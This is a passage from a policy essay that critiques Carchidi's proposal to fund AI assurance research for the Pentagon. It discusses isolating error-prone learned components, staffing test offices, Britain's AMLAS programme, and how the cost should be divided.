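Carchidi also too quickly rejects the main alternative, which is to isolate an error-prone learned component from the rest of the system. Carchidi argues that the component would either endanger the whole system or contribute too little to be worth having, but earlier examples suggest otherwise. Pai's sign-reading network could in principle miss a sign in one image out of ten and still provide a useful alert, and learned agents flew the X-62A in dogfights while conventional software kept the aircraft within its limits. Some of the evidence against language models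 is also dated. In one test, GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of exam questions varied by 45.6 percent depending on the character that separated the examples, but OpenAI has since replaced that model several times.

The proposal would be easier to defend if it were read more broadly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a neuro-symbolic research agenda published in October, recommends building explicit boundaries around the large model and using failures found in tests to guide verification, rather than trying to make the model itself trustworthy. Under this broader reading, the money could also support runtime monitors and better test methods. Carchidi leaves room for this, saying that the researchers who advise on spending need not call their work neuro-symbolic, but wants them to avoid "excessive reliance on data-driven techniques". Applied strictly,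 that condition could exclude research on how much training data is enough. A sponsor would do better to define the problem, such as recognizing an unfamiliar vehicle, and compare rival techniques on the same images.

### Test ranges, data and staff

Money for assurance research might do more good if it were spent on staff. The Pentagon already knows how to run an independent test, collect winter images and keep a log of errors, but it often lacks the people to do so. A program can't benefit from a new method if it has nobody who can apply it.

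For staff, the conflict is fairly small. The Responsible AI office had seven vacant posts in February 2026, and the operational test office had 44 fewer civilian posts in January than before the cuts, according to the GAO's table. At an assumed $250,000 a year each, filling all 51 would cost about $13 million, or 6 percent of Carchidi's first-year budget. The department should fill these posts first, because the people in them would also judge whether a new method works.

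Test ranges and data cost more, but researchers need them as much as testers do. If the budget paid for methods but not data, researchers would be left studying small photographs of household objects. The department could release some images from a shared test range to researchers and keep the rest for acceptance tests. The range would then support both today's programs and the benchmarks that the National Academies want.

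### Britain's smaller program

British experience suggests that a useful result need not be expensive. The University of York's AMLAS method came out of a £12 million program with the Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering safety charity. That is about a hundredth of what Carchidi proposes. AMLAS gives teams a written procedure that is free to use, though it does not solve the hard technical problems. One success is not a fair sample of what such programs achieve, and it does not show how total British or European spending compares with American spending.

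### Dividing the bill

Those who benefit from assurance research should pay for it. Companies should pay to make their own commercial models reliable, and buyers can encourage this by asking for evidence of reliability in contracts. Each program should pay for its own test images and monitors. A central Pentagon fund is the natural sponsor for work on decoys, smoke and secret data, because every service would use the results. The NSF is better suited to fund methods that carmakers, hospitals and aircraft manufacturers could also use. Foundations can start such work quickly, as Open Philanthropy did, but public safety should not depend on a private donor's continued interest.

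Providing new money for assurance research matters as much as creating a program for it. DARPA's budget was $3.50 billion in fiscal 2021, slightly less than in fiscal 1996 after adjusting for inflation. If the agency had to fund $200 million a year of assurance research from a budget of that size, it would have to cut everything else by about 6 percent.

No published evidence establishes how much to spend on assurance research. One percent of the fiscal 2026 request for autonomy and AI would be $134 million a year, enough for several competing projects on each of the most important gaps and a shared collection of images. This figure is based on a judgment about scale rather than a calculation of benefits. Congress could commit the money for five years but release the later installments only if program offices had tried the early results. It could also require the Pentagon to report assurance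 research as a separate budget item, which would cost almost nothing and would show whether current spending is closer to $10 million or $1 billion.
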